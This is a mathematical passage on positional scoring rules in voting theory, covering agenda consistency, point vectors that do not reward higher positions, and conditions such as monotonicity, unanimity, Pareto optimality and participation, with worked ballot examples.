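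The other direction leads to Kemeny's rule. *Independence of infeasible alternatives* requires that the outcome for a feasible set depend only on how the voters rank its members. Suppose one voter has a in position i and b below it in position j, and another has the two swapped. Their scores cancel, so a and b tie. If the first voter moves a and b to any other positions, with a still above b, the tie must remain, so the new score must equal s(i, j). All pairs of positions therefore carry the same weight. The Borda count violates this condition, as it violates Arrow's, because alternatives placed between a and b change the difference in their scores.

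A positional rule can satisfy independence by deleting the infeasible alternatives from the ballots and then awarding points afresh, but it then violates even local agenda consistency. For Condorcet's 81 voters, the Borda count gives the ranking bac, with b directly above a. If only a and b are feasible and we recompute the points from the shortened ballots, a beats b by 41 to 40.

| Rule | Local agenda consistency | Full agenda consistency | Independence of infeasible alternatives |
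|---|---|---|---|
| Borda points on the full ballots | yes | yes | no |
| Borda points recounted for each feasible set | no | no | yes |
| Kemeny's rule | yes | no | yes |
| Cubed distances | yes | no | no |

With three or more alternatives, no bivariate scoring rule has a "yes" in all three columns. Lederer connects this with Arrow's theorem, by which only dictatorships satisfy the Pareto principle, full agenda consistency and independence together. Scoring rules and Kemeny's rule each violate one of the last two. Lederer prefers to weaken agenda consistency, arguing that it requires choices between pairs to be transitive, which experiments have shown to be unrealistic.

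### How agenda consistency replaces separability

Lederer's reinforcement and agenda consistency together imply separability, Smith's single condition on merging electorates. Suppose that every winning ranking for V has a above b, while for W some have a above b and some b above a. By agenda consistency, if only a and b are feasible, V chooses the ranking ab alone, and W chooses both ab and ba. The only ranking they share is ab, so by reinforcement V ∪ W chooses ab alone. Agenda consistency, applied from the pair back to the full set, then puts a above b in every winning ranking for V ∪ W, which is the strict case of separability. In the tied case, both electorates choose ab and ba, so the union does too.

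Kemeny's rule is not agenda consistent, so it can order two candidates one way in the full ranking and the other way when they are compared alone. In the fifteen-voter example, the first group ranks a above b by 3 votes to 2. The second group also ranks a above b, but only because of c, since b beats a head to head by 6 votes to 4.

The two theorems still do not imply each other, because they concern different kinds of function. Listing all the ways to break its ties turns any social welfare function into a social preference function. The reverse is not always possible. If three voters rank the candidates abc, bca and cab, Kemeny's rule returns those same three rankings. No single ranking with ties corresponds to this set, since a complete tie would allow all six possible rankings.

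### Faithfulness and the order of the points

Smith's theorem allows any points, whereas Lederer's scoring rules never give a lower position more points than a higher one. The difference comes from *faithfulness*, a condition on elections with one voter and two feasible alternatives, x and y. If the voter prefers x to y, then xy must be a winning ranking, and for at least one such ballot it must be the only winning ranking.

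This is a weaker version of an older condition. Young and Levenglick call a function faithful if, when there is only one voter, the collective ranking is that voter's own. Plurality does not satisfy their condition, because it ties b and c when the only voter ranks a first, b second and c third. It does satisfy Lederer's, which allows ties as long as at least one pair of positions is not tied.

For a bivariate rule, the first half of the condition means that s(i, j) ≥ 0 whenever i is the higher position, and the second half means that s(i, j) > 0 for some pair. For a positional rule, s(i, i + 1) = sᵢ − sᵢ₊₁, so the points cannot increase down the ballot and cannot all be equal. The vector (1, 2, 0) fails the condition. If a single voter casts the ballot abc and only a and b are feasible, the rule with this vector ranks b alone at the top.

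In the general theorem, faithfulness also rules out functions that return all rankings for every feasible set smaller than the full one. Such a function would automatically satisfy local agenda consistency, and its output on the full set would be almost unrestricted. Lederer adds in a footnote that, for positional rules, replacing both local agenda consistency and faithfulness with full agenda consistency yields Smith's result with arbitrary points.

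That is not quite enough, as an example with three alternatives shows. The six rankings split into two trios, abc, bca, cab and acb, bac, cba. Suppose a function returns whichever trio contains more of the ballots, or all six rankings if the numbers are equal, and always returns both orders for a feasible set of two. It is anonymous, neutral, continuous and reinforcing, and it is agenda consistent because each trio contains both orders of every pair. Yet it is not a scoring rule, because a scoring rule that always tied every pair would return all six rankings every time.

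The footnote becomes correct if we also require that some electorate rank some pair without a tie. This condition excludes the trio function but does not favour either direction, so (1, 2, 0) and its reverse both satisfy it. Apart from ruling out the constant rule and functions like the trio function, faithfulness contributes only the order of the points to the characterisation of positional rules.

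## Points that do not reward higher positions

Neither Smith's theorem nor Young's includes a condition like faithfulness, so both allow rules that give a lower position more points than a higher one. For example, the point vector (0, 1, 0) gives one point to each voter's second choice and none to the first.

### Three classes of point vector

The gap between two neighbouring positions, sᵢ − sᵢ₊₁, can be positive, zero or negative. This sorts the point vectors into three classes:

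- Strictly decreasing vectors, where every gap is positive. The Borda count is the standard example.
- Non-increasing vectors with flat stretches, where no gap is negative but at least one is zero. Plurality and antiplurality belong here, and so does the constant rule, whose gaps are all zero.
- Unordered vectors, where at least one gap is negative. Examples are (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (2, 0, 1).

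Adding the same constant to every position's points, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, never changes the sign of the gap between the points for two positions. All the vectors that define the same rule therefore belong to the same class, so no rescaling turns an unordered vector into a non-increasing one.

With four alternatives, every non-increasing vector that ends in zero is a weighted sum of (1, 0, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 0), with the gaps between consecutive scores as the weights. Voting theorists call these three k-approval rules because each voter gives one point to each of their top k alternatives. The Borda vector (3, 2, 1, 0) is the sum of all three. A vector that gives a lower position more points than a higher one needs a negative weight. With three alternatives, for example, (0, 1, 0) is (1, 1, 0) minus (1, 0, 0), or antiplurality minus plurality.

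For the nine voters of the running example (four abc, three bca, two cba), the vector (0, 1, 0) counts second places. Since b has six, c three and a none, the ranking is b, c, a. The vector (0, 0, 1) counts last places. Since a has five, c four and b none, the ranking is a, c, b. The vector (2, 0, 1) gives a 13 points, c 8 and b 6, so the ranking is again a, c, b.

All three vectors satisfy every condition in the theorems, because the earlier arguments that point systems satisfy them do not depend on the order of the points. Under (0, 1, 0), for example, a and c tie among the six voters who cast abc or cba, since neither gets any second places. Among the other three voters, who cast bca, c leads a by three points to none. Separability therefore requires c to finish above a among all nine voters, and it does.

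The Archimedean property also holds. For example, if copies of the nine voters join a hundred voters who all rank the candidates acb, b overtakes c at the 34th copy.

### Rearranging the positions

A short argument shows why the conditions admit such rules, and it does not use Smith's theorem. Choose one rearrangement of the positions, say "first and second place change places". Rewrite every ballot in this way, so that abc becomes bac, and then apply some rule F to the rewritten ballots. The result is a new rule, F′. If F satisfies the four conditions, so does F′:

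- *Anonymity.* If two voters exchange ballots, their rewritten ballots also change hands, and F ignores the exchange.
- *Neutrality.* Renaming alternatives and rearranging positions can happen in either order. Exchanging the names a and c turns abc into cba, and the rearrangement then gives bca. Starting with the rearrangement gives bac, and exchanging the names again gives bca.
- *Separability.* Merging two electorates and then rewriting the ballots gives the same profile as rewriting first and merging afterwards. Whatever F guarantees for the rewritten electorates, F′ guarantees for the originals.
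- *The Archimedean property.* Rewriting n copies of an electorate gives n copies of the rewritten electorate.

For winner sets, consistency and continuity carry over from F to F′ in the same way.

If a theorem characterizes a class of rules using only some or all of these conditions, the class must contain F′ whenever it contains F, since the conditions hold equally well when positions are exchanged. The rules with non-increasing points do not form such a class, because exchanging the top two positions turns the Borda count into the rule with points (1, 2, 0). No proof can therefore derive the order of the points from these conditions alone.

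Scoring ballots with an unordered vector gives the same totals as rearranging the ballots and scoring them with a non-increasing vector. The rearrangement comes from sorting the points from highest to lowest and moving each position to the place where its points end up. For (2, 0, 1), second and third place swap, so the ballots abc, bca and cba become acb, bac and cab. The Borda count on four acb, three bac and two cab ballots gives a, b and c totals of 13, 6 and 8, the same as (2, 0, 1) gave on the original ballots. The argument also covers generalised point systems, with the same rearrangement for every vector in the chain. For example, swapping second and third place turns plurality with ties broken by last places, (1, 0, ε), into plurality with ties broken by second places, (1, ε, 0).

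For collective rankings, we can also get reversed rules by reversing every outcome instead of the ballots. This too preserves all four conditions, and it replaces s by −s. The two reversals have the same effect under the Borda count, but not under plurality. Plurality on reversed ballots counts last places, with points (0, 0, 1), and ranks the nine-voter example a, c, b. Plurality with the outcome reversed has points (0, 1, 1) and ranks the example c, b, a.

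Myerson's version of the theorem, for winner sets, allows a ballot to be any element of a finite set, so it need not have a first place. (The "ordering assumption" that his title drops is the assumption that ballots are rankings. Smith and Young never assumed anything about the order of the points.) Suppose each voter writes down a single name. Electing the alternative that the most voters name satisfies his three conditions, and so does electing the one that the fewest name, because the conditions do not determine whether a name counts for or against an alternative. His neutrality condition requires only that every renaming of the alternatives have some matching renaming of the votes. With three alternatives, it even permits a rule under which the ballot "a" counts for b, "b" for c, and "c" for a.

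Myerson also considers a condition called *nonreversal*. Roughly, if a change in some voters' ballots can help one alternative against another in one electorate, the same change must never have the opposite effect in another electorate. He shows that reinforcement implies nonreversal, so every scoring rule satisfies it, including those that give a higher position fewer points. Under (0, 1, 0), a voter who switches from abc to bac raises b to the top, which takes a point from b and gives one to a. The switch therefore helps a against b in every electorate. This effect is perverse, but nonreversal requires only that it be consistent across electorates.

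### One sixth of a circle

The theorems admit many scoring rules besides those that give more points to higher positions. If we draw the points for m positions independently from the same continuous distribution, all m! orders are equally likely, so the chance that the points fall at every step from first place to last is 1/m!. This is one half for two alternatives, one sixth for three, one in 24 for four, and less than one in three million for ten.

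The same fraction is the ordered region's share of a geometric figure. Subtracting its average from each point vector and rescaling the result to length one gives every non-constant rule with a single point vector exactly one location. These locations form a circle for three alternatives and the surface of a ball for four. Rearranging the positions rotates or reflects the figure, which carries the ordered region onto other regions of the same size. The ordered region and these copies together cover the whole figure and overlap only on their boundaries.

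For three alternatives, the ordered region is a 60-degree arc, with plurality at one end, antiplurality at the other, and the Borda count halfway between them. The table shows the results for the nine voters under vectors spaced 30 degrees apart around the circle.

| Degrees from plurality | Points | Class | Ranking of the nine-voter example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0, 0) | flat stretch | a, b, c |
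| 30 | (2, 1, 0) | strictly decreasing | b, a, c |
| 60 | (1, 1, 0) | flat stretch | b, c, a |
| 90 | (1, 2, 0) | unordered | b, c, a |
| 120 | (0, 1, 0) | unordered | b, c, a |
| 150 | (0, 2, 1) | unordered | b, c, a |
| 180 | (0, 1, 1) | unordered | c, b, a |
| 210 | (0, 1, 2) | unordered | c, a, b |
| 240 | (0, 0, 1) | unordered | a, c, b |
| 270 | (1, 0, 2) | unordered | a, c, b |
| 300 | (1, 0, 1) | unordered | a, c, b |
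| 330 | (2, 0, 1) | unordered | a, c, b |

Vectors on opposite sides of the circle give opposite rankings. All six rankings of three alternatives occur on the circle, but ordered points produce only the first three in the table. Ordered points can never put c above b, because c has fewer first places than b (two against three) and fewer places in the top two (five against nine).

With three alternatives, the full circle yields all six rankings whenever the position difference of a and b is not a multiple of the position difference of b and c. An official who could choose any points after seeing the ballots could then make any alternative win. If the points had to be ordered, the official in the example could still make either a or b win, but not c.

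For four alternatives, the surface of the ball divides into 24 triangles, one for each order of the points. In the triangle where points never increase from a higher position to a lower one, the corners are the three k-approval rules, the edges contain the other vectors that give adjacent positions equal points, and the interior contains the strictly decreasing vectors. The edges and corners have no area, so including or excluding them does not change the triangle's share of the surface, 1/24. This fraction measures how much freedom the conditions leave in choosing the points, but it is little indication of how many rules anyone would want to use, since people do not choose points at random.

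### Who counts as a scoring rule

Authors disagree about whether the definition of a scoring rule requires points to decrease from higher to lower positions. Smith and Young allow any real numbers, and so does Merlin. His definition does not yet require the points to decrease, and after the proof he repeats that they "need not be decreasing".

Young contrasted this with the convention of Peter Fishburn, whose *summation* functions require lower positions to earn fewer points. Fishburn (1973) defines them in *The Theory of Social Choice* as functions that choose a set of winners. For each profile, it must be possible to give every alternative a number for each voter so that the numbers respect each voter's preferences and the alternatives with the largest sum win. If a voter strictly prefers x to y, x must get the larger number from that voter.

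This definition is stricter than Smith's and Young's about order but much looser otherwise, because the numbers may change with the whole profile. As Fishburn points out, it therefore covers Duncan Black's method, which elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winner otherwise. It also covers plurality, since for any profile one can make the numbers for lower places tiny and adjust those for first places so that the plurality winners have equal sums. It does not cover antiplurality. If the only voter casts abc, antiplurality elects both a and b, but any numbers that follow the ballot's order put a ahead.

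If we also require each voter's numbers to depend only on that voter's ballot, and the function to be symmetric, a summation function becomes a scoring function with one fixed vector, in which each position earns fewer points than the one above it. This convention includes the Borda count but excludes plurality, so it is the narrowest of the conventions.

Lederer takes a middle course. Points may never rise on the way down the ballot, and first place must earn more than last, which admits plurality and antiplurality but excludes the constant rule. Besides the footnote on Smith's arbitrary points, mentioned earlier, another discusses the choice itself. It concedes that the definition works without these assumptions, but argues that a rule with unordered points "violates several desirable properties", and cites numerous authors who exclude such points for this reason. (The footnote says that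 these authors assume "non-decreasing" scores, an evident slip for "non-increasing".)

Computer scientists who study voting often define scoring rules so that a higher position never earns fewer points than a lower one, too. *The Complexity of the Possible Winner Problem over Partitioned Preferences* (2018) studies ballots that rank groups of candidates without ordering those within a group, and asks whether a given candidate could still win once voters complete them. Its scoring rules have whole-number points that never increase from one position to the next one down, and first place must earn more than last. The paper calls this requirement the "monotonicity constraint", but it applies to the points, whereas monotonicity here concerns how the rule responds to a changed ballot.

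Other authors keep the wide definition and call a vector *proper* if it is non-increasing and not constant.

| Convention | Borda count | Plurality | Antiplurality | Constant rule | (0, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and Young | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Lederer | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Fishburn, with one fixed vector | yes | no | no | no | no |

### The case for each convention

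The main argument for the wide definition is that it gives the axioms separate roles. Conditions on merging electorates establish that a rule adds up points, and another condition can then determine the order of those points. Smith kept monotonicity separate in this way, but according to the survey by Chebotarev and Shamis, Fine and Fine included it among their basic axioms a year later. Their theorem gives ordered points directly, but its statement alone does not show that additivity never depended on monotonicity.

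In Arrow's theorem, as with scoring rules, the Pareto principle determines the direction of the rule and the other conditions determine its form. Fishburn proves a version without the Pareto principle for three or more alternatives. Unless the collective order of some pair is restricted regardless of what voters prefer, independence and a transitive collective ranking imply that there is either a dictator or what he calls a suppressed individual, whose strict preferences the collective ranking always reverses. Adding the Pareto principle rules out the suppressed individual.

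Points that do not reward higher positions are also useful in elimination methods, where they pick the alternative to remove. With three alternatives, instant runoff removes the top scorer under (0, 1, 1), Coombs' rule under (0, 0, 1), and Baldwin's rule under (0, 1, 2). Freeman and colleagues' characterisation of these methods therefore needs the version of the theorem for winner sets that does not require non-increasing points.

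A more radical defence is that "first place" is only a label. If voters list the alternatives from worst to best, (0, 1, 2) is the ordinary Borda count. Even when ballots run from best to worst, a voter who prefers a to b to c and knows that the points are (1, 2, 0) can cast bac, which gives a two points, b one and c zero. If everyone did this, the outcome would be the Borda ranking of their true preferences. But this defence of (1, 2, 0) requires voters to misreport their preferences, and first place means best on a ballot that asks for a ranking from best to worst.

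Authors who prefer the narrow definition take points to measure utility or merit. Lederer interprets a positional scoring rule as assuming that all voters assign the same utility to a given position, and as ranking the alternatives by total utility. Borda similarly wrote of degrees of merit. On this interpretation, the scores (0, 1, 0) contradict the ballots because they assign more utility to a voter's second choice than to the first. If every voter casts abc, the rule ranks b first and ties a with c. Lederer calls such rules "not particularly appealing", and it is hard to think of a context in which someone would propose them for choosing a winner. For work on how scoring rules behave in practice, such as how often they elect the Condorcet winner, the narrow definition excludes little of interest and avoids repeating the same exception in every theorem.

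But a characterisation that uses the narrow definition needs a matching axiom. *Consistent Approval-Based Multi-Winner Rules* gives an example for committees of fixed size, where each voter approves a set of candidates. Under a *counting rule*, a voter who approves x members of a committee, and y candidates in all, gives that committee f(x, y) points, where f must never fall as x rises. Symmetry, consistency and continuity are not enough to characterise these rules, so the theorem adds *weak efficiency*, which implies that a committee never improves when some of its members are replaced with candidates nobody approves. The paper remarks that Smith's and Young's theorems would need an analogous axiom if their definition required non-increasing points.

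The rearrangement argument explains why, since exchanging "approved" and "not approved" on every ballot does not violate symmetry, consistency or continuity. In the paper's example, 66 voters approve a, b and c, 33 approve only d, and one approves only e. Counting approvals elects a, b and c to a committee of three. After the exchange, e has 99 approvals, d has 67, and a, b and c have 34 each, so the committee is e, d and any one of the other three.

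Symmetry, separability and the Archimedean property characterise the scoring rules if any real points are allowed. An author who combines these original axioms with the narrow definition, which requires non-increasing points, gets a false statement, because the rule with points (0, 1, 0) satisfies all three axioms but does not meet that definition.

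## Which conditions force which order of the points

The rearrangement argument works because anonymity, neutrality, separability and the Archimedean property do not refer to which of two alternatives a voter prefers. A condition that puts the points in order must refer to this preference. Several well-known conditions do, but some allow neighbouring positions to earn the same points while others do not, and two familiar conditions on winners allow last place to earn more than second.

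### Monotonicity

Smith used monotonicity, which applies when a finishes at least as high as b and one voter then moves a up the ballot without changing the order of the other alternatives. It requires that a still finish at least as high as b, and strictly above b if it was strictly above before. According to Smith, point systems are monotonic exactly when their points are in "the natural order".

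Suppose the points never increase on the way down the ballot, and a voter lifts a from position j to a higher position i. Then a gains sᵢ − sⱼ ≥ 0 points. Each alternative that a passes drops one place and gains no points, and the rest keep their points. So a's lead over every other alternative grows or stays the same.

For the other direction, suppose the points are (2, 0, 1) and there are six voters, one for each possible ballot. Every alternative is first twice, second twice and last twice, so all three tie with 6 points. Now the voter who cast cba moves a above b, changing the ballot to cab. Alternative a goes from last to second and loses a point, while b goes from second to last and gains one. The totals for a, b and c are now 5, 7 and 6, so raising a has moved it from a tie for first to the bottom.

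The same construction works whenever position i earns fewer points than position i + 1. With one voter for each of the m! ballots, all candidates tie. If a voter who has b in position i and a in position i + 1 exchanges the two, a loses as many points as b gains and finishes strictly below b, even though the voter has raised a. A monotonic point system therefore satisfies s1 ≥ s2 ≥ … ≥ sm.

This argument allows neighbouring positions to earn equal points. Under plurality, moving a from third place to second changes nothing, and the condition as stated allows this. Merlin gives a stricter condition, under which if a finishes at least as high as b, and one voter who preferred b switches to preferring a, then a must finish strictly above b. It extends to more than two alternatives the idea in May's theorem that extra support breaks a tie. Plurality fails it, because the six voters' alternatives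 all remain tied after the change from cba to cab. A point system passes exactly when its points strictly decrease from each position to the next. It then passes even if the voter also rearranges the rest of the ballot, because the ballot's contribution to a's lead over b still changes from negative to positive.

The introduction to Smith's 1973 paper leaves unclear whether "the natural order" allows neighbouring positions to earn equal points. The weaker definition of monotonicity allows this and so counts plurality and antiplurality as monotonic, while the stricter one excludes them. Later work often follows the weaker reading. For example, *Measuring Majority Power and Veto Power of Voting Rules* (2018) calls a scoring rule monotonic if its points never increase down the ballot and first place earns more than last. Below, "monotonicity" means the weaker condition and *strict responsiveness*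 means the stricter one.

### Unanimity and extra voters

Two other conditions on collective rankings look quite different from monotonicity:

- *Unanimity.* If every voter prefers a to b, then b does not finish strictly above a.
- *The extra-voter condition.* A new voter who prefers a to b never hurts a against b. If a finished at least as high as b before, it still does, and if it finished strictly above b, it stays there.

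Unanimity and the extra-voter condition each hold exactly when a system's points are non-increasing. If the points are non-increasing, every ballot that ranks a above b adds zero or more to a's lead over b. Conversely, if a single voter puts a in position i and b in position i + 1, a's lead is sᵢ − sᵢ₊₁. This voter alone is a unanimous electorate, so unanimity rules out a negative lead. If the same voter joins an electorate in which a and b tie, a's lead is again sᵢ − sᵢ₊₁, and the extra-voter condition rules out a negative lead.

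Under (2, 0, 1), a single abc voter produces the ranking a, c, b, which violates unanimity. One ballot is enough to check a point system, because the system satisfies all three conditions if the collective ranking for a single voter never reverses any of that voter's preferences.

They coincide because separability lets us build a unanimous electorate from single voters, or add a single voter to any electorate, and still determine the order of a and b. For monotonicity, when a changes places with its neighbour b, its lead over b changes by twice the gap in points between the two positions, and its lead over any other alternative changes by that gap. All three conditions therefore depend on the signs of the same m − 1 gaps between adjacent positions.

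Without separability, a rule can satisfy unanimity without being monotonic. Instant runoff satisfies unanimity, apart from ties, because if every voter ranks a above b, then b has no first places while a is still in the running. But it is not monotonic, as the earlier example with seventeen voters showed.

Strict unanimity requires that a finish strictly above b whenever every voter prefers a to b. Under the strict extra-voter condition, if a and b are tied, adding a voter who prefers a to b must put a ahead. The case of a lone voter again shows that sᵢ > sᵢ₊₁ for every i, so the points must be strictly decreasing.

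Strict unanimity is Arrow's Pareto principle. Plurality violates this principle as well as independence. If the only voter ranks c first, a second and b third, plurality ties a and b because neither has a first place. Antiplurality also violates both conditions, since it ties c and a on this ballot. Among the three classic rules, only the Borda count satisfies the Pareto principle.

This is a weak objection to plurality as a way of choosing a winner, since the tie in the example is between two losers. The tie matters more under Arrow's idea of a ranking as a contingency plan. If c is unavailable, plurality ranks a and b as equally good replacements, although the only voter prefers a.

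Young and Levenglick's faithfulness also forces strictly decreasing points, unlike Lederer's weaker version.

### Faithfulness for winners

If a rule reports only winners, monotonicity means that a winner still wins after a voter raises it. In the six-voter example, all three alternatives win under (2, 0, 1) at first, but only b wins after the voter raises a. The same argument therefore shows that monotonicity for winner sets also forces non-increasing points.

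The strict counterpart is a condition of a theorem by Terzopoulou and Endriss in *A generalization to networks of Young's characterization of the Borda rule* (2022). If y is a winner and a voter who ranks x above y swaps them, y must become the only winner. For complete rankings, this again forces strictly decreasing points. Plurality, for example, violates the condition because a three-way tie remains when a voter changes from cba to cab.

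Faithfulness for winner sets requires that a lone voter's favourite be the only winner. With one voter, the totals are the entries of the point vector, so the condition means that s1 exceeds every other entry. It does not restrict the order of the remaining entries, so the vector (2, 0, 1) passes even though third place earns more than second. Plurality and the Borda count also pass. Antiplurality fails because a lone abc voter elects both a and b.

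Consistency extends this protection to larger electorates. If a is among the winners and a new voter who ranks a first joins, then a wins alone, because it is the only candidate that wins both among the original voters and with the new voter alone. But the voter's other preferences have no such protection. The vector (4, 0, 3) is also faithful, yet if one voter casts abc and another casts bac, a and b get 4 points each and c gets 6, so c wins alone although both voters put it last.

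### Pareto-optimal winners

An alternative is *Pareto-optimal* if there is no other alternative that every voter prefers to it. Strictly decreasing points guarantee that all winners are Pareto-optimal, since an alternative that everyone prefers to b always has more points than b. Antiplurality does not, because it elects b as well as a when the only ballot is abc. The exact condition for non-increasing vectors is due to Llamazares and Peña, in *Scoring rules and social choice properties*. Let p be the first position that earns the same points as the next one down. The winners are always Pareto-optimal if and only if there is no such position, or

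(s1 + s2 + … + sm)/m > sₚ.

In words, the first flat step must lie below the average number of points per position. (Llamazares and Peña write the condition for vectors with s1 = 1 and sm = 0, but it does not depend on this scaling.)

Suppose that every voter prefers a to b, and that b wins. No ballot gives b more points than a, so b must tie with a, and every ballot must give the two the same number of points. Then b earns at most sₚ, the highest score shared by two positions, on each ballot. But a winner must earn at least the average over all alternatives, which is (s1 + … + sm)/m points per voter. So b cannot win if sₚ is below this average.

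If sₚ is at least the average score, m − 2 voters are enough to produce the unwanted winner. Suppose they all put a in position p and b in position p + 1, and the other alternatives rotate through the remaining positions. Then a and b each earn sₚ from every voter. The other alternatives all have the same total, which is no larger because sₚ is at least the average, so a and b both win.

With four alternatives, (3, 2, 2, 0) fails the condition because its first repeated score, 2, is above the average score, 7/4. If two voters cast the ballots cabd and dabc, a and b get 4 points each, and c and d get 3 each. So b ties with a for first place, although both voters prefer a to b. The vector (5, 2, 2, 0) meets the condition because its average is 9/4. On the same two ballots, c and d win with 5 points each.

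If the first two positions earn the same points, the rule always fails the condition, because the average cannot exceed s1. Plurality satisfies it for any number of alternatives, since its first flat step is at zero, and is the only k-approval rule that does. Llamazares and Peña also found that the points used in the Eurovision Song Contest, for the FIFA Ballon d'Or and in Formula One satisfy the condition. These points fall at every step until they reach zero.

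Even the rules that fail have a weaker guarantee if their points are non-increasing. If everyone prefers a to another alternative, that alternative can win only if a also wins. Methods based on majority votes can lack this guarantee. *Paradoxes of voting* (Fishburn 1974) studied a procedure that holds a sequence of majority votes and eliminates the loser of each. If three voters rank the alternatives badc, adcb and cbad, b first beats a, then c beats b, and finally d beats c, each time by 2 to 1. Alternative d wins, although all three voters prefer a to it.

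The theorem of Llamazares and Peña covers only non-increasing vectors. Outside that class, (2, 0, 1) can elect an alternative that every voter ranks below the same other one. If the ballots are abc and bac, all three alternatives get 2 points, so c is among the winners although both voters put it last. This cannot happen with (3, 0, 1). Such an alternative is never first on any ballot, so it earns at most 1 point per voter, which is less than the average of 4/3, and it cannot win. The same reasoning applies to any vector in which every position after the first earns less than the average.

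Merlin lists Pareto optimality among the conditions that would give sⱼ ≥ sⱼ₊₁. This is correct for collective rankings, where the strict form also rules out equal points for neighbouring positions. Pareto optimality is not enough for winner sets, because the scoring rule (3, 0, 1) is faithful and elects only Pareto-optimal alternatives, yet gives last place more points than second.

### Participation

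The *participation* condition, which concerns voters who join or stay at home, excludes (3, 0, 1). For winner sets, it requires that if a wins, an extra voter who prefers a to b cannot produce a result in which b wins and a does not. A violation is called the no-show paradox. Non-increasing points satisfy participation, because the new ballot never reduces a's lead over b.

Under (3, 0, 1), suppose three voters cast bca and three cast cba. Alternatives b and c tie for first with 9 points each, and a has 6. If a seventh voter casts abc, the totals for a, b and c become 9, 9 and 10. The new voter's last choice, c, now wins outright instead of tying with b, the voter's second choice.

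Participation forces non-increasing points. Myerson proved that a non-constant rule satisfying his three conditions can produce any non-empty set of winners, so some electorate has exactly a and b as winners. If position i is higher than position j but earns fewer points, we can copy this electorate until the other alternatives are too far behind for one ballot to matter, and then add a voter who ranks a in position i and b in position j. Then b wins alone, although the new voter prefers a. Participation is a natural choice for anyone who wants ordered points without referring to a ranking of the losers.

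### Systems with tie-breaking vectors

The proofs about monotonicity, unanimity and extra voters use only addition and comparison of points, so they also apply to the combined points s¹ + εs² + ε²s³ + … of a generalised point system. The first vector that gives two positions different points decides which of them earns more. A generalised system is therefore monotonic exactly when, for every two adjacent positions, either all the vectors give both the same points or the first vector that doesn't gives more to the higher position.

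Plurality followed by the tie-breaker (0, 1, 0) is monotonic, even though (0, 1, 0) is unordered. The tie-breaker gives second place more points than first, but this does not matter because plurality already ranks first place higher. Plurality gives second and third place 0 points each, and there the tie-breaker favors second place. The ordered tie-breaker (1, 1, 0), as shown earlier, defines the same rule. The tie-breaker (0, 0, 1), by contrast, gives third place more points than second, where plurality is flat, and adding a multiple of (1, 0, 0) cannot change this.

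Such a repair is possible for every monotonic chain. The second vector can rise only at steps where the first falls, so adding a large enough multiple of the first cancels those rises. With four alternatives, for example, (2, 1, 1, 0) followed by (0, 5, 1, 4) is monotonic. Adding five times the first vector to the second gives (10, 10, 6, 4), which never increases. The same method works for the third vector and all later ones, so every monotonic generalised system has a chain of only non-increasing vectors.

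The strict conditions also require that at least one vector change at every step from one position to the next. Plurality with ties broken by Borda points meets this requirement for any number of alternatives. It therefore satisfies Arrow's Pareto principle, which plain plurality violates, but it lacks the Archimedean property. With three or more alternatives, a rule that compares first places before anything else cannot satisfy both the Pareto principle and the Archimedean property.

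### Comparing alternatives under all ordered points

Restricting the points to non-increasing ones can settle the order of two alternatives before anyone chooses a particular vector. For each k from 1 to m, let Aₖ be the number of voters who put a in one of the top k places. If there are n voters, a's total is

(s1 − s2)A1 + (s2 − s3)A2 + … + (sₘ₋₁ − sₘ)Aₘ₋₁ + n·sₘ.

The points for a position are the points for last place plus all the gaps below that position. A candidate's score therefore includes the gap below position k once for every ballot that ranks the candidate in the top k. Llamazares and Peña call these top-k counts "cumulative standings". In the nine-voter example (four abc, three bca, two cba), b is first on three ballots and in the top two on all nine. Both gaps are 1 under the Borda count, so b gets 3 + 9 = 12 points, as before.

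Let Bₖ be the same count for b. Then a finishes at least as high as b under every non-increasing vector if and only if Aₖ ≥ Bₖ for every k below m. If the inequalities hold, a's lead is a sum of products of non-negative numbers. If the inequality fails for some k, the k-approval rule puts b ahead. If the inequalities hold and at least one is strict, a finishes above b under every strictly decreasing vector.

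| Alternative | First places | Places in the top two |
|---|---|---|
| a | 4 | 4 |
| b | 3 | 9 |
| c | 2 | 5 |

Only the order of b and c is settled for the nine voters. How a compares with each of them depends on the points, because a has more first places than either but fewer places in the top two.

Without the restriction on the order of the points, no alternative would finish strictly above another under every scoring vector. If a finishes strictly above b under some vector s, it finishes strictly below b under −s, which Smith's and Young's theorems also allow. Two alternatives keep the same order under all real vectors only if they hold each position equally often, and then they always tie.

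A narrower class of vectors settles more. *Measuring Majority Power and Veto Power of Voting Rules* calls a scoring rule *convex* if its gaps are positive and never shrink on the way up the ballot. The Borda count qualifies, and so does (1, t, 0) for any positive t up to 1/2. With three alternatives, we can write a's lead over c as

(g1 − g2)(A1 − C1) + g2(A1 + A2 − C1 − C2),

where g1 and g2 are the upper and lower gaps and Cₖ is the top-k count for c. Under a convex rule, neither g1 − g2 nor g2 is negative. Among the nine voters, the two brackets that follow them are 2 and 1, so every convex rule ranks a above c. The order of a and b stays open even within this class, because a needs t below 1/6. The restriction to convex rules is also harder to justify, since it amounts to assuming that the difference between a first and a second choice matters at least as much as the difference between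 a second and a third. Borda's argument for equal gaps was that the ballots do not contain this kind of information.

### What ordered points do not secure

A Condorcet winner can lose to the same rival under every strictly decreasing scoring vector, as in Condorcet's example with 81 voters. This is the last of the five paradoxes Fishburn examined.

Even when higher positions never earn fewer points, a scoring rule can elect an alternative that most voters put last. In the running example, five of the nine voters put a last, yet a wins under plurality. Llamazares and Peña proved that a non-increasing, non-constant vector prevents this if and only if the average of its entries is at least (s1 + sm)/2. The condition is sufficient because an alternative that a majority puts last averages less than (s1 + sm)/2 points per voter, while a winner must average at least as much as the entries do. The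 Borda count meets the condition with equality, and k-approval meets it when k is at least m/2.

With the points (1, t, 0), the condition is t ≥ 1/2, so some strictly decreasing vectors fail it. Under (3, 1, 0), for example, suppose thirteen voters cast four ballots abc, two acb, three bca and four cba. Then a wins with 18 points to 17 each for b and c, although seven of the thirteen voters put a last. Formula One's points fall much further below the threshold. Llamazares and Peña treat each race as a voter, and with first place scaled to 1, the points for all positions in the 2013 season added up to 4.04. With 22 drivers, the sum would have had to be at least 11.

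The collective ranking can also change completely when an alternative drops out. Fishburn studied this effect in *Inverted orders for monotone scoring rules* (1981). As Kamwa and Merlin (2014), in *Scoring Rules over Subsets of Alternatives*, summarise the result, there is always a profile for which removing any one candidate reverses the ranking of the others. They give an example with 102 voters and four candidates, in which one particular removal has this effect whatever ordered points we use before and after it. The ballots are:

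- 12 abcd, 6 abdc, 6 adbc, 3 adcb;
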